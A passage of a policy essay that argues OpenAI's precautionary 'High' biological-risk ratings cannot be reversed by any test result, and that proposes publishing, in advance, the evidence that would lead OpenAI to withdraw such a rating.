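If no result could lower a High rating, readers can learn from it what OpenAI has decided to do, but very little about the model. A critic could fairly call the rating a policy rather than a finding. OpenAI partly concedes this by usually writing that it is "treating" a model as High. A company might sensibly adopt such a policy and apply biological safeguards to all its strong models without testing them first. But it should then justify the policy by its benefits and drawbacks, not by test scores that could not have changed the decision.

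A defender could reply that reversal hardly matters, because better models arrive before anyone can finish the research it requires. By August 2026, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5 thinking several times and was treating its latest models as High too. Spending millions of dollars to show that a retired model was slightly below High would not change how OpenAI treats any model in use.

This is a good reply for OpenAI's strongest models but a weaker one for small models. A company may keep releasing cheap models that are no better at biology than its flagships from a year or two earlier, and a finding about an old flagship would then apply to a new product. Such a finding would matter even more for an open-weight model, because a High rating could prevent its release.

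Old models are also useful for checking the tests. If a large trial showed that GPT-5 thinking gave novices little help despite outscoring experts in virology, OpenAI would know that a high virology score is weak evidence of High capability, and could interpret Astra's score more accurately. The reply also assumes that each generation is better at what novices need, but OpenAI's ProtocolQA scores have barely changed since o3.

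OpenAI has little incentive to find out whether a model rated High actually lacks the capability. It has already built the safeguards, and withdrawing the rating by mistake could be disastrous. If the withdrawal were correct, most of the benefit would go to biologists whose legitimate questions the models refuse to answer.

### Stating the conditions in advance

One remedy is for OpenAI to publish, along with each precautionary rating, the evidence that would make it withdraw the rating. For a biology rating, the conditions might be:

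- **Tests:** a version of the model retrained for misuse stays below the threshold, by a stated buffer, on tests that OpenAI has already named as necessary for High.
- **Trial:** an outside group runs a laboratory trial that excludes a stated rise in novices' success.
- **Updates:** OpenAI repeats the tests before it releases any more capable version.
- **Review:** OpenAI reopens the question if new tools or techniques make the model much more useful.

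The condition on updates would address most of the readiness argument, because OpenAI could lower one model's rating without assuming that its successors were harmless.

Fixed conditions could tempt a company to aim for them, for example by choosing tests that its model is likely to fail. They could also become outdated, as Anthropic found with its sixfold buffer. OpenAI could allow for this by changing the conditions when it has good reason, provided it does so publicly and before it sees the results. Outdated tests would also tend to err on the side of caution, since almost every new model passes a saturated test.

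OpenAI mentioned pre-registered thresholds to METR but did not share them. These may already give it part of what it needs. If publishing them would help attackers, OpenAI could deposit them with an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute before testing each model. The Preparedness Framework revision that OpenAI announced in August 2026 would be a good time to add conditions for withdrawing a High rating, but the announcement does not mention such conditions.
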